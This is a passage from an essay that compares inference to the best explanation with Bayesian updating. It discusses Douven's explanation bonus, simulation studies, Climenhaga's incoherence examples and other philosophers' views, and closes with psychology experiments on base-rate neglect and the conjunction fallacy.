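Douven also pointed out that she could reach the same posteriors without breaking Bayes' rule if she started from different priors. Pettigrew objects that these priors would conflict with the known chances. In the coin example, a bonus of 0.4 makes her 80% confident that the coin is A after heads, and 12.5% confident after tails, when coin B gets the bonus. For Bayes' rule to produce both figures while heads keeps its overall probability of 0.6, she would have to start out believing that coin A lands heads about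 91% of the time, but she knows that it does so 80% of the time. Changing the overall probability of heads doesn't help, because no value gives the known chance of heads for both coins.

Other philosophers, including Patrick Maher and Brian Skyrms, replied that a loss in one respect can be worth accepting for a gain in another. This seems a reasonable answer to the Dutch book argument taken alone, since few people will ever meet a bookmaker who offers this particular series of bets. Pettigrew agrees that being open to a sure loss doesn't by itself make someone irrational.

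He thinks a stronger argument is one about ordinary decisions, which builds on a theorem from 1976. Suppose that, if the coin lands heads, someone will offer the bettor a ticket for 0.75 that pays 1 if the coin is A. With the bonus, she will value the ticket at 0.8 and buy it. But before the toss she can work out that, if the coin lands heads, the ticket will be worth only 2/3 by her present probabilities. By those probabilities, she expects to lose about 0.05 on average if she plans to use the bonus, and nothing if she plans to use Bayes' rule. More generally, the theorem shows that whatever decision someone will face, her present probabilities never favor planning to update by another rule over planning to update by Bayes' rule. That doesn't guarantee that Bayes' rule will in fact do better, since her priors may be badly wrong. But if she has reason to think they are, she should correct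 them, and the same argument then applies to the corrected priors.

### What the bonus buys

Douven's case for the bonus rests largely on computer simulations. The best known uses eleven coins, whose chances of landing heads are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The computer repeatedly tosses one of them, and two simulated reasoners try to work out which coin it is. Both begin by treating all eleven as equally probable. One uses Bayes' rule, and the other gives a bonus to whichever coin best explains the tosses so far. For each coin, Douven ran 1,000 sequences of 500 tosses and recorded when each reasoner first gave the correct coin a probability above 0.9. The reasoner with the bonus typically reached that threshold sooner, even when Douven counted only the cases in which the probability then stayed above 0.9. Douven thinks this speed could matter to a researcher who hopes to announce a new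 medical treatment before her competitors do.

The reasoner with the bonus was faster but also made more mistakes, as a review of Douven's book *The Art of Abduction* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* notes. The reviewer suspects that the bonus has the same effect as using Bayes' rule and settling for less than 90% confidence. Someone in a hurry could use Bayes' rule with that lower threshold instead, and would then know how confident she really was.

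Pettigrew uses an absurd rule to show that speed is a poor measure. Someone using this rule ignores the first nine tosses. After the tenth, she becomes certain that the coin is the one whose chance of heads matches the share of heads so far, and she never changes her mind. If she ever reaches the truth, she does so at the tenth toss, so on Douven's measure her rule is faster than the other two. But it will often leave her certain of something false.

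Douven also compared the accuracy of the probabilities using the Brier score. This adds up the squared differences between the probability given to each hypothesis and the truth, which counts as 1 for the true hypothesis and 0 for the rest, so lower scores are better. At each of the five points he checked over 1,000 tosses, the bonus was more likely than Bayes' rule to have produced the more accurate probabilities. However, its large losses outweighed its narrow wins, so Bayes' rule had the better expected score.

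Douven thinks it can be reasonable to care more about being the more accurate most of the time than about the average. Pettigrew compares this to a drug with three equally probable outcomes. Two are slight improvements, and the third is a condition far worse than the original one. The drug helps in most cases, but it doesn't seem reasonable to take it. He adds a theorem for people who would weigh risks differently. Take any prior together with an updating rule that departs from Bayes' rule. There is always another prior which, together with Bayes' rule, gives greater total accuracy whatever the facts turn out to be. (The theorem assumes that accuracy is measured by something like the Brier score, on which people expect to do best with the probabilities they actually hold.)

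In a 2017 paper with Sylvia Wenmackers, Douven had the simulated reasoners work in groups. After each round of tosses, they also averaged their probabilities with those of members who roughly agreed with them. Some bonus rules now beat Bayes' rule on average Brier score for most of the coins. But the supposedly Bayesian groups followed Bayes' rule only for the tosses. Pettigrew points out that a Bayesian would treat other people's opinions as evidence about the tosses those people had seen, rather than average them.

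The largest reported advantage for a bonus comes from *Inference to the Best Explanation in Uncertain Evidential Situations* (Trpin and Pellert, 2019). Its two simulated reasoners watch the coin in poor light and can only be, say, 80% sure that it landed heads. One uses Jeffrey conditionalization, the standard extension of Bayes' rule to uncertain evidence. It calculates the probabilities after heads and after tails, then averages them with weights of 80% and 20%. The other reasoner does the same but adds a bonus of 0.1 to the best explanation. In 55,000 simulations of up to 1,500 tosses each, the reasoner with the bonus was the first to become at least 95% confident of the right coin in 49% of runs, against 16% for the other reasoner. It was also more often the first to become that confident of a wrong coin (30% against 24%). After 1,000 tosses, its average Brier score was 0.02, compared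 with 1.06 for the other reasoner.

These striking numbers probably result more from how each reasoner kept its records than from explanation. After each toss in these simulations, the side that the reasoners thought more likely to have come up was always the one that had. Trpin and Pellert's rule kept a running count of those sides to decide which coin should get the bonus, so it had in effect a perfect record of the tosses. The other reasoner kept no such count. With a coin that always landed heads, its probability for heads on the next toss settled near 80%, the same as its confidence in each glimpse of a toss. Each new toss then looked as expected, so it stopped learning. A Bayesian who had noticed how reliable these glimpses were would have given them more weight.

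In *Assessing inference to the best explanation posteriors*, De Pretis, Glielmo and Landes (2025) used a test closer to a practical problem, an economic model in which simulated traders follow four different strategies and together set the price of an asset. The task was to infer two unknown features of one strategy from the resulting prices, and the hypotheses were 289 combinations of those features. They were dissatisfied with Douven's bonus because nobody knows how large it should be and only the best explanation receives it. They instead gave each hypothesis credit according to how well it explained the prices, using several measures of explanatory quality.

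They judged the results by how close the probabilities came to the true values and how well they forecast prices. One explanation-based rule did best in 15 of 20 scenarios, and Bayes' rule did best in 3. The winning rule multiplies each hypothesis's likelihood by its posterior. Because all the priors were equal, this amounted to squaring the likelihoods, as if the same evidence had arrived twice. Many of the differences were small. In one of the two versions of the market, the winning rule and Bayes' rule had scores for closeness to the true values that differed by about 1% or less in four of five cases. In each of these five cases, all the rules gave the same hypothesis the highest probability, and in four of them that hypothesis was wrong.

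The way the researchers chose the evidence also favored confident rules. They used the single outcome that the true hypothesis made most likely, instead of drawing one at random from what that hypothesis might produce. In the betting example, the most likely result is heads for coin A and tails for coin B. If those were the only results anyone saw, a person who treated heads as proof of coin A would never be wrong. With real tosses, she would be wrong in a third of the cases where the coin landed heads. De Pretis and colleagues themselves warn against sweeping claims for either approach.

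None of these simulations tests the kind of disagreement in the medical example, where a bonus overrides unequal base rates, because their hypotheses all began equally probable. The true hypothesis was also always on the list, so there was never a bad lot. When the priors are very unequal, even a small fixed bonus can change which hypothesis comes out ahead. If the rare disease counts as the best explanation of the patient's symptoms, a bonus of 0.1 raises its probability from 6% to more than 98%. A bonus of 0.001 raises it to about 42%, ahead of the common illness at 39%.

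Douven could reply that the bonus should vary, since he thinks the right rule depends on the situation. But a suitable bonus for diagnosis would depend on how often the best explanation of a set of symptoms is true, and anyone who knew that could use Bayes' rule instead.

### When the best explanations conflict

The Dutch book depends on how someone changes her probabilities over time. Climenhaga (2017) argues in *Inference to the Best Explanation Made Incoherent* that a bonus can also make her probabilities inconsistent with each other at a single moment.

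His example has four urns, each holding four balls. One has only white balls, one has only black, one has two of each, and one has three black and one white. Someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she picks at random between the all-white urn and the all-black urn. If it lands tails, she picks at random between the two mixed urns. You can't see the coin or tell which urn she chose, but you draw a black ball from it.

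If you ask which urn the black ball came from, the best explanation is the all-black urn, because all four urns were equally probable to begin with and this one made a black ball certain. If you ask how the coin landed, the best explanation is tails, because the chance of a black ball was 5/8 after tails and only 1/2 after heads. But the all-black urn was available only after heads, so someone who infers the best explanation in answer to both questions believes two things that can't both be true.

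Kuipers's comparative rule leads to the same conflict. Tails is closer to the truth than heads only if the coin landed tails, and the all-black urn is closer to the truth than the other urns only if the coin landed heads.

Requiring explanations to be good enough may avoid the conflict here, because the probability of the all-black urn is only 4/9. Climenhaga therefore adds a murder case in which the jury asks who killed the victim, why, and whether the killer planned it. The evidence leaves three equally probable stories:

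- Plum did it in self-defense without planning to.
- Plum planned it for money.
- Green planned it in self-defense.

Plum, self-defense and planning each have a probability of 2/3, and each is the best explanation at its own level, but no story contains all three. In cases with more questions, the same conflict can arise however high the probability required for assertion, as long as it is below certainty. This part of the argument doesn't count against IBE alone, since anyone who turns high probabilities into flat assertions faces the same problem. A Bayesian can avoid it by reporting the three probabilities, which are consistent with each other.

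Someone who uses a bonus can't do the same. After a black ball, "the coin landed heads" and "this is the all-black urn" must be true or false together, and Bayes' rule gives both a probability of 4/9, or 44%. With a bonus of 1/8 for the best answer to each question, the probability of the all-black urn rises to 55%, while that of heads falls to 36% because the bonus goes to tails. She would sell a ticket on heads for 36 cents and pay 55 cents for one on the all-black urn, although both pay out in the same circumstances. She would lose 19 cents whatever happened, even without changing her mind between the bets.

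Douven and Wenmackers tried to rule out such cases by requiring that the bonus for "A or B" be the sum of the bonuses for A and for B. If the all-black urn gets the bonus, heads then gets it too, and the probabilities are consistent. But heads then gets a bonus for explanation even though tails explains the black ball better. The probability of heads also depends on where the bonus goes. It is 55% if the bonus goes to the best urn and 36% if it goes to the best result of the coin toss. Bayes' rule doesn't have this problem, which is why the probability of the common illness stayed at 63% when it was divided into strains.

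Another repair is to give the bonus only to complete descriptions of what happened, such as "heads and the all-black urn", and to work out every other probability from those. This is also consistent, and it is easy with four urns. Climenhaga objects that nobody can list complete descriptions in real life, and that people rarely want an explanation in that form. A doctor whose patient has headaches and chest pain may want to know which conditions are causing them, such as high blood pressure or bronchitis, and which habits led to those conditions, such as smoking or a poor diet. Her answers to the two questions need to be consistent with each other. Climenhaga and Pettigrew both think that she can still use explanation as a guide, as long as she doesn't add a bonus to the probabilities Bayes' rule gives.

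## Whether explanation has a place inside Bayes' rule

Many philosophers agree with van Fraassen that an explanation bonus is a mistake, but few think explanation is useless to a Bayesian. Bayes' rule combines a prior with a likelihood, and someone has to supply both numbers. If explanatory merit helps to set them, the posterior already reflects it, and a bonus would count it twice.

Dellsén divides views of this kind into constraining, emergent and heuristic accounts. On a constraining account, rationality requires people to favor better explanations when they choose their probabilities. On an emergent account, people who choose their priors on other grounds still tend to give better explanations higher probabilities. On a heuristic account, judging explanations is a shortcut for people who can't calculate the probabilities.

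### Okasha's doctor

In 2000 Samir Okasha gave an example of explanatory reasoning that matches Bayes' rule without mentioning probability. A doctor is examining an injured child who has either pulled a muscle or torn a ligament. She thinks a torn ligament is the better explanation because, at that age, torn ligaments are common and pulled muscles are very rare. The symptoms are also just what a torn ligament would cause, whereas a pulled muscle would usually cause different ones.

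She gives the priors when she says how common the injuries are, and she compares the likelihoods when she discusses the symptoms. Both are higher for the torn ligament, so their product is higher, and so is its posterior. Suppose 200 of 1,000 injured children have a torn ligament and 20 have a pulled muscle, and these symptoms appear in 90% of the torn ligaments and 30% of the pulled muscles. Then 180 children have the symptoms from a torn ligament and 6 from a pulled muscle, so the torn ligament is 30 times as probable.

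Now suppose the patient is an adult, and that the rates are reversed among injured adults, so that 20 in every 1,000 have a torn ligament and 200 have a pulled muscle. A torn ligament still fits the symptoms three times as well as a pulled muscle does. But only 18 of the 1,000 have these symptoms from a torn ligament, while 60 have them from a pulled muscle, so a torn ligament is less than a third as probable as a pulled muscle.

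Okasha held that anyone who thinks one hypothesis explains the evidence better than another must give the better explanation a higher prior, a higher likelihood, or both. The torn ligament meets this condition even in the adult, because its likelihood is higher. So favoring better explanations is consistent with Bayes' rule, but the best explanation may not be the most probable one.

We could guarantee that the better explanation is also the more probable one by counting a diagnosis as the better explanation only if its posterior is higher. Roche and Sober, in *Explanatoriness is evidentially irrelevant*, attribute this reading to Okasha and remark that "inference to the best hypothesis" would be a better name for the result. Lipton considered this reading nearly empty.

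Lange (2020), in *Putting explanation back into "inference to the best explanation"*, objects that Okasha's condition can fail altogether. In his example, Jones has an infection. Contact with infected matter would explain it, but antibodies in his blood would not, because they are an effect of the infection. Yet the antibody hypothesis has both the higher prior (10% against 1%) and the higher likelihood (40% against 20%). Okasha could restrict his condition to hypotheses that would each explain the evidence if true, but Lange replies that non-explanatory factors also affect priors and likelihoods, and can still outweigh the explanatory ones.

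### Choosing priors by explanatory merit

When two theories make exactly the same predictions, as special relativity and Lorentz's ether theory do, their likelihoods are always equal, so no observation can change their relative probability. If special relativity deserves more belief because it explains better, its prior has to be higher.

Purely subjective Bayesianism gives nobody a reason to assign better explanations higher priors. It requires only that people's probabilities be consistent with each other and change by Bayes' rule. Someone who starts out 90% confident in the ether theory and 10% confident in special relativity has broken no rule, and will stay at those figures as long as the two theories predict the same experimental results.

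Weisberg (2009), in *Locating IBE in the bayesian framework*, raises a problem for people who want to keep both IBE and Bayes' rule. He argues that IBE loses much of its substance if it has to fit whatever priors a person happens to have, and that otherwise there must be objective standards for priors. Weisberg prefers objective standards that include explanatory merit. Michael Huemer and Ted Poston have defended similar views, and Lipton also thought that explanatory judgements help people arrive at both priors and likelihoods.

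Huemer's account of where such standards come from starts with the problem of induction. Suppose a coin of unknown bias has landed heads ten times in a row. If we started by treating every possible sequence of eleven tosses as equally probable, the chance of heads on the next toss would still be 1/2, because two sequences remain and they differ only in the last toss. On this prior, we could never learn anything about future tosses from past ones. If we instead started by treating every possible bias as equally probable, the chance of heads on the next toss would be 11/12. Huemer argues that we should start from the biases, because the coin's bias helps explain the outcomes of the tosses and not the other way round.

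Dellsén is not convinced by arguments of this type. He argues that wanting to avoid skepticism about induction doesn't show that rationality requires the priors that avoid it. He also points out that a constraining account can accommodate any preference, explanatory or not, because any preference can be written into the priors.

Huemer's argument is still attractive, because everyone who learns from experience relies on some prior that permits learning. But it supports less than a defender of IBE might want, because it only concerns which possibilities to treat as equally probable when we know nothing else. It doesn't justify a doctor in raising the prior of a rare disease above its known frequency on the grounds that the disease would explain the symptoms well.

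Frank Cabrera argues in *Can There Be a Bayesian Explanationism?* (2017) that some of the usual explanatory virtues make a hypothesis more informative rather than more probable. Van Fraassen said much the same of explanatory merit in general. If Cabrera is right, no general rule can convert explanatory merit into a higher prior. He suggests using IBE to decide which hypotheses are worth pursuing as research programs, and using Bayes' rule to calculate their probabilities.

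### How better explanations can come out ahead anyway

Leah Henderson proposes in *Bayesianism and Inference to the Best Explanation* (2014) that Bayesians don't need a rule about explanation. In her view, if they assign priors and likelihoods by their own standards, the calculation will favor better explanations. Her main example of explanatory merit is freedom from fine-tuning, meaning that a theory can account for the data without very particular values for its adjustable quantities.

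The contest between Copernicus and Ptolemy shows how this can work. Mars, Jupiter and Saturn look brightest when they are opposite the sun in the sky. On Copernicus's theory this has to happen, whatever the planets' speeds, because the Earth is then passing between the planet and the sun, which is when the planet is closest. On Ptolemy's theory, each planet moves around a small circle, or epicycle, whose center orbits the Earth. The planet is closest when it is opposite the sun only if it goes around its epicycle at the same rate as the sun goes around the Earth.

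Suppose Ptolemy's theory allows 100 equally probable speeds for the epicycle of Mars, only one of which matches the observation. The observation then has a probability of 1 under Copernicus's theory and 1/100 under Ptolemy's. If the theories began equally probable, Copernicus's is now 100 times as probable as Ptolemy's, even without extra credit for being a better explanation.

Timothy McGrew argued in 2003 that a theory's ability to explain many kinds of facts can raise its likelihood in a similar way. Suppose a rival theory gives each of two facts a probability of 1/10 and treats them as independent, so the probability of both is 1/100. If a unifying theory also gives the first fact a probability of 1/10 but implies that the second follows from it, the probability of both is 1/10. Ordinary likelihoods then favor the unifying theory by a factor of ten.

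These results depend on the priors. If astronomers had good reason to expect the epicycle to keep pace with the sun, the factor of 100 would shrink or disappear. The theories' prior probabilities might also have differed greatly. Lange notes that before Galileo's telescopic discoveries, a scientist could have admired Copernicus's explanation and still thought Ptolemy's theory more probable, because Ptolemy's theory fit the accepted physics. On emergent accounts, the priors should be "natural", but Dellsén observes that defenders of these accounts still have to explain why the natural priors are the correct ones.

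Lange has another objection, which also applies to Lipton, McGrew and Okasha. If we add to Ptolemy's theory the exact speed that gives the right result, the observation has a likelihood of 1, but the theory's prior is 100 times smaller because it now specifies one speed out of 100. Both versions have the same explanatory defect, a suspicious coincidence between the epicycle and the sun, but it lowers the likelihood of the original version and the prior of the new one. Lange thinks an account of explanatory merit should treat the same defect in the same way.

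This may be a good criticism of a theory of scientific reasoning, but it doesn't change the answer. Prior times likelihood is the same for both versions, so Copernicus's theory has the same advantage over each.

Lange's own proposal, which has more practical interest, is that people use the explanations of similar facts to learn what kind of explanation to expect. Dellsén gives the example of household electronics. If devices that stopped working have usually had one faulty component, that is a reason to suspect a single fault when the remote control stops working. The simple explanation gets a higher probability because simple explanations have been correct in similar cases. A doctor whose elderly patients often have several conditions at once would have less reason to look for a single cause.

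On this view, no list of virtues applies everywhere, and other evidence can override an attractive explanation. The sun and moon look nearly the same size from Earth because the sun is about 400 times as wide as the moon and about 400 times as far away. A common cause would explain this match better than coincidence does, but Lange notes that the evidence favors coincidence. His proposal also avoids Voltaire's objection, that we need a reason to expect the world to be lovely, because it requires only a record of which kinds of explanation have turned out to be correct for which kinds of fact. A Bayesian can treat such a record as a base rate.

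### A shortcut that gives a ranking

Defenders of the heuristic account accept Bayes' rule as the standard of good reasoning but doubt that people can apply it directly, partly because psychologists have found systematic errors in how people handle probabilities. They treat choosing the best explanation as a shortcut. In *The Heuristic Conception of Inference to the Best Explanation*, Dellsén works out what this shortcut can and can't achieve.

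His example is a detective who finds a woman dead from a gunshot wound, with no suicide note. Her brother reported the death. The detective thinks of three hypotheses: the brother shot her, she shot herself, or the brother hired an assassin. The brother's guilt explains the lack of a note better than suicide does, which corresponds to a higher likelihood. Hired killings are very rare, so the brother is a more plausible killer than an assassin, which corresponds to a higher prior. The detective ranks the brother first without calculating anything, much as people can line up by height without a tape measure.

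She can't tell from this how probable it is that the brother did it. For that, she would have to divide prior times likelihood by P(E), the probability of the evidence. P(E) is a sum over every hypothesis that could have produced the evidence, including those nobody has formulated. She can judge how well a hypothesis explains the death only if she has thought of it.

Okasha's doctor has the same problem. If 5 in every 1,000 injured children have these symptoms from something she hasn't considered, the probability of a torn ligament is about 94%. If 500 do, it is about 26%, yet her two remarks are true in both cases.

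This limit differs from the bad lot objection, which concerns lists that leave out the true hypothesis. The detective may have the right answer on her list and still be unable to say how probable it is.

Lipton suggested comparing a hypothesis with its denial, since a hypothesis more probable than its denial has a probability above one half. This has the same weakness as adding "none of these" to the list, because "the brother didn't do it" doesn't explain the death, so any specific hypothesis would explain it better than its denial does. Dellsén adds that if explaining the evidence better counted as having a higher likelihood, the evidence would raise the probability of every hypothesis on a complete list. That is impossible, since those probabilities add up to 100% both before and after the evidence is taken into account.

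Dellsén allows an exception when there is good reason to think that every alternative, including the unknown ones, would be a very poor explanation. He thinks scientists have such a reason in the case of the atomic theory of matter and Darwin's theory of natural selection, which is why they can be nearly certain of both. The detective has no good reason to think the alternatives are all that poor.

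For her, the ranking is mainly useful for choosing a working hypothesis. She can question the brother and test his sleeves for gunpowder before she looks for a hired killer. But the top-ranked hypothesis isn't always the one to investigate first, because a less probable one may be much easier to test.

### Does it matter that a hypothesis would explain the evidence?

Roche and Sober oppose all attempts to treat explanatory merit as evidence in its own right. Let W be the statement that H would explain E if both were true. They claim that once we know E, learning W should not change the probability of H:

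P(H | E and W) = P(H | E)

Roche and Sober say that E "screens off" W from H. In their example, a large random sample of people over 50 shows that 30% of them were heavy smokers before that age, but that 70% of those who later got lung cancer were. Joe, who wasn't in the sample, has lung cancer, so the probability that he was a heavy smoker should rise from about 30% to about 70%. We then learn that if he did smoke heavily, his smoking would explain his cancer. Roche and Sober think the probability should stay at about 70%, because the sample frequencies already determine it.

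The statistician R. A. Fisher once suggested that a gene might cause both a craving for cigarettes and lung cancer. If so, Joe's smoking wouldn't explain his cancer. But 70% of people with lung cancer would still have been heavy smokers, so the cancer would be equally good evidence that he smoked. (The difference would matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to quit.)

*Is explanatoriness a guide to confirmation?*, by Roche and Sober, makes the same point with a genetic example that doesn't involve a sample. Jack has one copy of a rare gene, and he is either Jill's father or her brother. In both cases, the probability that Jill has the gene too is one half. Jack's gene would explain Jill's only if he is her father, but learning that he is her father doesn't change the probability.

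They extend the argument to priors. A prior is often the posterior from an earlier update, so if explanatory merit didn't affect that posterior, it doesn't affect the prior. A prior that rests on no observations is harder to discuss, but they doubt that explanation could help there either. The hypothesis that Joe smoked heavily, for example, explains a lot if he gets lung cancer and much less if he doesn't, so before anyone has observed anything, we can't tell how much it will explain.

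McCain and Poston, in *The Evidential Impact of Explanatory Considerations*, reply that an explanation can make a probability more resilient, meaning less likely to change with new evidence. In their example, Tom and Sally draw ten balls from an urn of 1,000, putting them back afterwards, and get five blue and five red. Both give the next ball a 50% chance of being blue. Only Sally knows that the balls are made of a strange material that explodes if anyone stores the two colors in unequal numbers. The next ten balls are all blue. Tom should now expect more blue balls, but Sally should stay at 50%.

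Roche and Sober (2014), in *Explanatoriness and evidence*, answer that Sally's probability stays the same because of what she knows about explosions, and that it makes no further difference that this knowledge also explains the 50%. This seems right, though the example shows that two people can report the same probability and have very different reasons to keep it.

McCain and Poston also cite Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had known about it for decades, but Einstein's discovery that general relativity explains it surely made the theory more probable. Roche and Sober reply that the increase came from learning that the theory implies the orbit. An ideal Bayesian, who knows all the logical consequences of every theory, would have taken that into account from the beginning. No actual scientist knows all those consequences, and people often find out a theory's likelihood by working out how the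 theory would explain an old observation, as the heuristic account would lead us to expect.

Climenhaga (2016), in *How Explanation Guides Confirmation*, challenges the smoking example. He argues that if smoking and cancer had no explanatory connection (neither causes the other and they have no common cause), the pattern in the sample would be a fluke, and we shouldn't expect it to hold for Joe. Learning that smoking sometimes causes cancer rules out a fluke, so it should make us more confident that Joe smoked.

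Suppose we are 90% sure that smoking and cancer are connected and leave a 10% chance that the correlation is a fluke. The probability that Joe smoked is 70% if there is a connection and 30% if there isn't. Overall the probability is 66%, and learning that smoking causes cancer raises it to 70%. With a huge sample, the chance of a fluke might be one in a thousand, so the same discovery would barely raise the probability.

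Roche and Sober reply that a random sample lets us estimate the frequencies in the population it came from, whatever their cause. If Joe is a random member of that population, we can use those frequencies for him. They add that some correlations are reliable even without an explanatory connection. In Sober's imaginary example, the price of bread in Britain and the sea level in Venice both rise steadily for unrelated reasons, so a high value of one is a good sign of a high value of the other. Climenhaga thinks that once we know the date, we can't learn anything about one from the other.

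Both sides seem partly right. Someone with a large random sample does not need the explanation to make a prediction about another member of the same population. But if they apply the figures to a different country or a later generation, they need a reason to think the pattern will hold there, and knowing its cause is often the best reason available.

By 2017, Roche and Sober had limited their thesis to "a wide range of realistic cases" involving sample frequencies. They accept that W can be relevant given the right background information, but say the same is true of any other fact. They had earlier imagined that people in red vests happened to give more right answers than other people. A red vest would then be evidence that its wearer is right, but nobody would base a theory of inference on that.

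Lange has objected that this asks too much of IBE, since its defenders needn't claim that explanatory merit counts regardless of what else a person believes. Lange (2023), in *A false dichotomy in denying explanatoriness any role in confirmation*, continues to dispute Roche and Sober's conclusion that there is nothing special about explanatory merit. In the remote control example, Lange would say that a single fault is more probable because it would be the same kind of explanation as before. Roche and Sober could say that the record of past faults alone makes it more probable. Both sides could give the single fault the same probability and still disagree about the reason.

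### What someone who can calculate should report

When good frequency data are available, as in the original medical example, all these accounts support reporting that the patient most likely has the common illness. On a constraining account, explanatory merit helps to choose priors but doesn't justify ignoring observed frequencies. On an emergent account, the rare disease's likelihood already reflects how well it fits the symptoms. Someone who can calculate the probabilities doesn't need explanatory merit as a shortcut, and Roche and Sober would say that the quality of the explanation adds nothing to what the frequencies already show.

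The accounts differ on what a reasoner should do when nobody has counted the cases. If she accepts a constraining account, she would report a posterior that depends partly on her view of which hypothesis explains best, which another competent reasoner might not share. On Henderson's account, she would choose her priors without regard to explanation and report the resulting posterior without adjusting it. On Lange's account, she would first find out what kinds of explanation similar facts have had. She could also say which hypothesis she would investigate next, as Dellsén and Cabrera suggest, but this would not be a claim that the hypothesis is true.

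Being good at arithmetic doesn't remove the limit Dellsén identified. If the doctor can't estimate how often unlisted causes produce the child's symptoms, a computer can't work it out from her two remarks either. The doctor can report that a torn ligament is 30 times as probable as a pulled muscle, but she can't say whether its probability is 94% or 26%.

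## Whether a liking for good explanations misleads people

A doctor who can't calculate the probabilities may have to judge each diagnosis by how well it would explain the symptoms. On the heuristic account, this is a sensible shortcut as long as the explanations people prefer are usually the more probable ones. Psychologists have run experiments that bear on whether they are since the early 1970s.

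Dellsén's detective considered both how well each hypothesis would explain the evidence and how common such killings are. The most famous experiments suggest that people often consider only the first.

### Leaving out the base rate

In the cab problem, a cab is in a hit-and-run accident at night. In the city, 85% of cabs are green and 15% are blue. A witness says the cab was blue, and a court has found that this witness gets each color right 80% of the time in the same conditions. How probable is it that the cab was blue?

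Out of 100 cabs, the witness would correctly call 12 of the 15 blue ones blue and mistakenly call 17 of the 85 green ones blue. So 12 of the 29 cabs that the witness would call blue are blue, or 41%. Tversky and Kahneman (1981) report in *Evidential Impact of Base Rates* that the most common answer is 80%. People who give that answer are treating the likelihood of the witness's report if the cab was blue as if it were the posterior, the probability that the cab was blue given the report. Almost everyone answered 15% when the problem didn't include the witness, so people can use the base rate when they have nothing else to go on.

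In *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1972; better known in its 1973 journal version), Kahneman and Tversky told 85 people that psychologists had written descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. They told another 86 people that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone read the same five descriptions and estimated the probability that each person was an engineer. A description that justified an estimate of 50% in the first group would justify about 84% in the second, but the average estimates were 50% and 55%.

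One description, of a man called Dick, was deliberately uninformative. It said he was able, motivated and popular with his colleagues. Both groups typically put the probability that he was an engineer at 50%, but when given no description at all, they correctly answered 30% and 70%. A few irrelevant details led people to ignore a base rate they had just read and knew how to use.

Kahneman and Tversky thought people were judging by representativeness, which here means how closely someone resembles a typical engineer or lawyer. In these problems, resemblance plays much the same role as fit, though it isn't the same as explanatory merit. An engineer is more likely than a lawyer to spend his free time on mathematical puzzles, however few engineers there are.

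In a variant of the cab problem that bears more directly on explanation, the two companies are about the same size, but green cabs have 85% of the accidents. The correct answer is still 41%, but the median answer fell from 80% to 60%. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that the accident figures make people think of a cause, such as reckless drivers at the green company, while the number of green cabs on the road does not.

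They also cite a 1977 experiment in which Icek Ajzen asked participants how likely it was that a particular student had passed an exam. Some participants read that 75% of the class had passed, and others that 75% had failed. The two groups' estimates differed by 34 percentage points, presumably because the pass rate showed how hard the exam was. When Ajzen instead told participants that a researcher had deliberately chosen a sample in which 75% had passed or failed, the difference was only 12 points.

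People therefore seem to give a base rate more weight when it helps to explain the outcome. That is a problem in medicine, because the rarity of a disease makes the disease less probable but doesn't explain a patient's symptoms.

### Linda and the conjunction fallacy

The best-known example of the conjunction fallacy is about a fictional woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. In *Extensional vs. Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) asked 142 undergraduates which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. 85% of the students chose the second option, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

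"Feminist bank teller" fits Linda's history better than "bank teller" does, because feminist bank tellers are more likely to have such a history than bank tellers in general. Adding the gene variant to the rare disease also improved the fit.

Tversky and Kahneman tried hard to get rid of the fallacy. They showed 58 students an argument for each answer, and 65% preferred the one that appealed to Linda's resemblance to a feminist. They asked 60 others to bet on one of the statements for a chance to win $10, and 56% still chose the feminist bank teller. Training in statistics helped more. Of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% committed the fallacy.

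Medical training didn't seem to prevent this error. The researchers gave similar problems to 103 internists (specialists in adult medicine). In one, the patient had a blood clot in the lung, which often causes shortness of breath but hardly ever causes partial paralysis. The doctors tended to rank "shortness of breath and partial paralysis" above "partial paralysis". Across five such problems, an average of 91% made the error when both options were on the list.

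Some psychologists suspect that people misunderstand the question, taking "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who isn't a feminist" or "probable" to mean "plausible". *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?* reviews experiments designed to prevent this, for example by adding "bank teller and not a feminist" as a third option or by having people bet real money. Fewer people then committed the fallacy, but even with careful wording, a suitable scenario can produce it in more than half of judgements.

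If the error is real, what are people judging when they make it? Katya Tentori, Vincenzo Crupi and Selena Russo tested one answer in 2013. Their participants read that O. has a degree in violin performance, and then chose the most probable of three statements:

- O. is an expert mountaineer.
- O. is an expert mountaineer and gives music lessons.
- O. is an expert mountaineer and owns an umbrella.

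The first answer is correct. Most participants thought that O. was more likely to own an umbrella than to give music lessons, since almost everyone owns an umbrella. But the violin degree is much better evidence for the music lessons. If people committed the fallacy because the added detail was probable, they should have chosen the umbrella, but 83% of the wrong answers added the music lessons. In a second problem, about someone who is Swiss, 79% of the wrong answers added that the person can ski and 21% that the person has a driving license.

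People seem to respond more to how much the evidence raises a claim's probability (incremental evidence) than to how probable the claim ends up.

People may be rather good at judging incremental evidence. In a 2016 study, Tentori and her colleagues first surveyed 200 students at University College London, asking questions such as whether they could ski or liked cigars. They then asked other students there how probable each answer was for a male or a female student, and how much knowing the student's sex supported it. The judgements of support were more accurate than the judgements of probability, and more consistent when the students repeated the task about a week later.

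Relevance could also explain the violinist result. Once someone has mentioned a violin degree, music lessons are relevant to the conversation and umbrellas aren't. In *The conjunction fallacy*, Chung, Dorst and Mandelkern (2023) made the added detail relevant without changing its probability or how well the evidence supported it, and more people committed the fallacy. Support may still matter, but it probably isn't the only cause.

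### Explaining something makes it seem more probable

In the experiments described so far, nobody asked the participants to explain anything. Derek Koehler's *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) reviews studies in which people were asked to explain or imagine a possibility. Afterwards, they were more confident that it was true. Hirt and Markman describe the same effect for hypothetical future events, and Tešić and Hahn note that the research on explanation and confidence has been consistent.

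Koehler's account of why this happens fits well with the results on base rates. To explain how something could be true, people temporarily assume that it is true and consider how well it would account for the evidence. They learn something about its likelihood this way, but nothing about its prior or how well its rivals fit the evidence. A doctor who works out how a rare disease could have caused each of her patient's symptoms may become more confident in that diagnosis without learning anything new about the patient. Psychologists have weakened the effect by asking people to explain a second plausible outcome as well.

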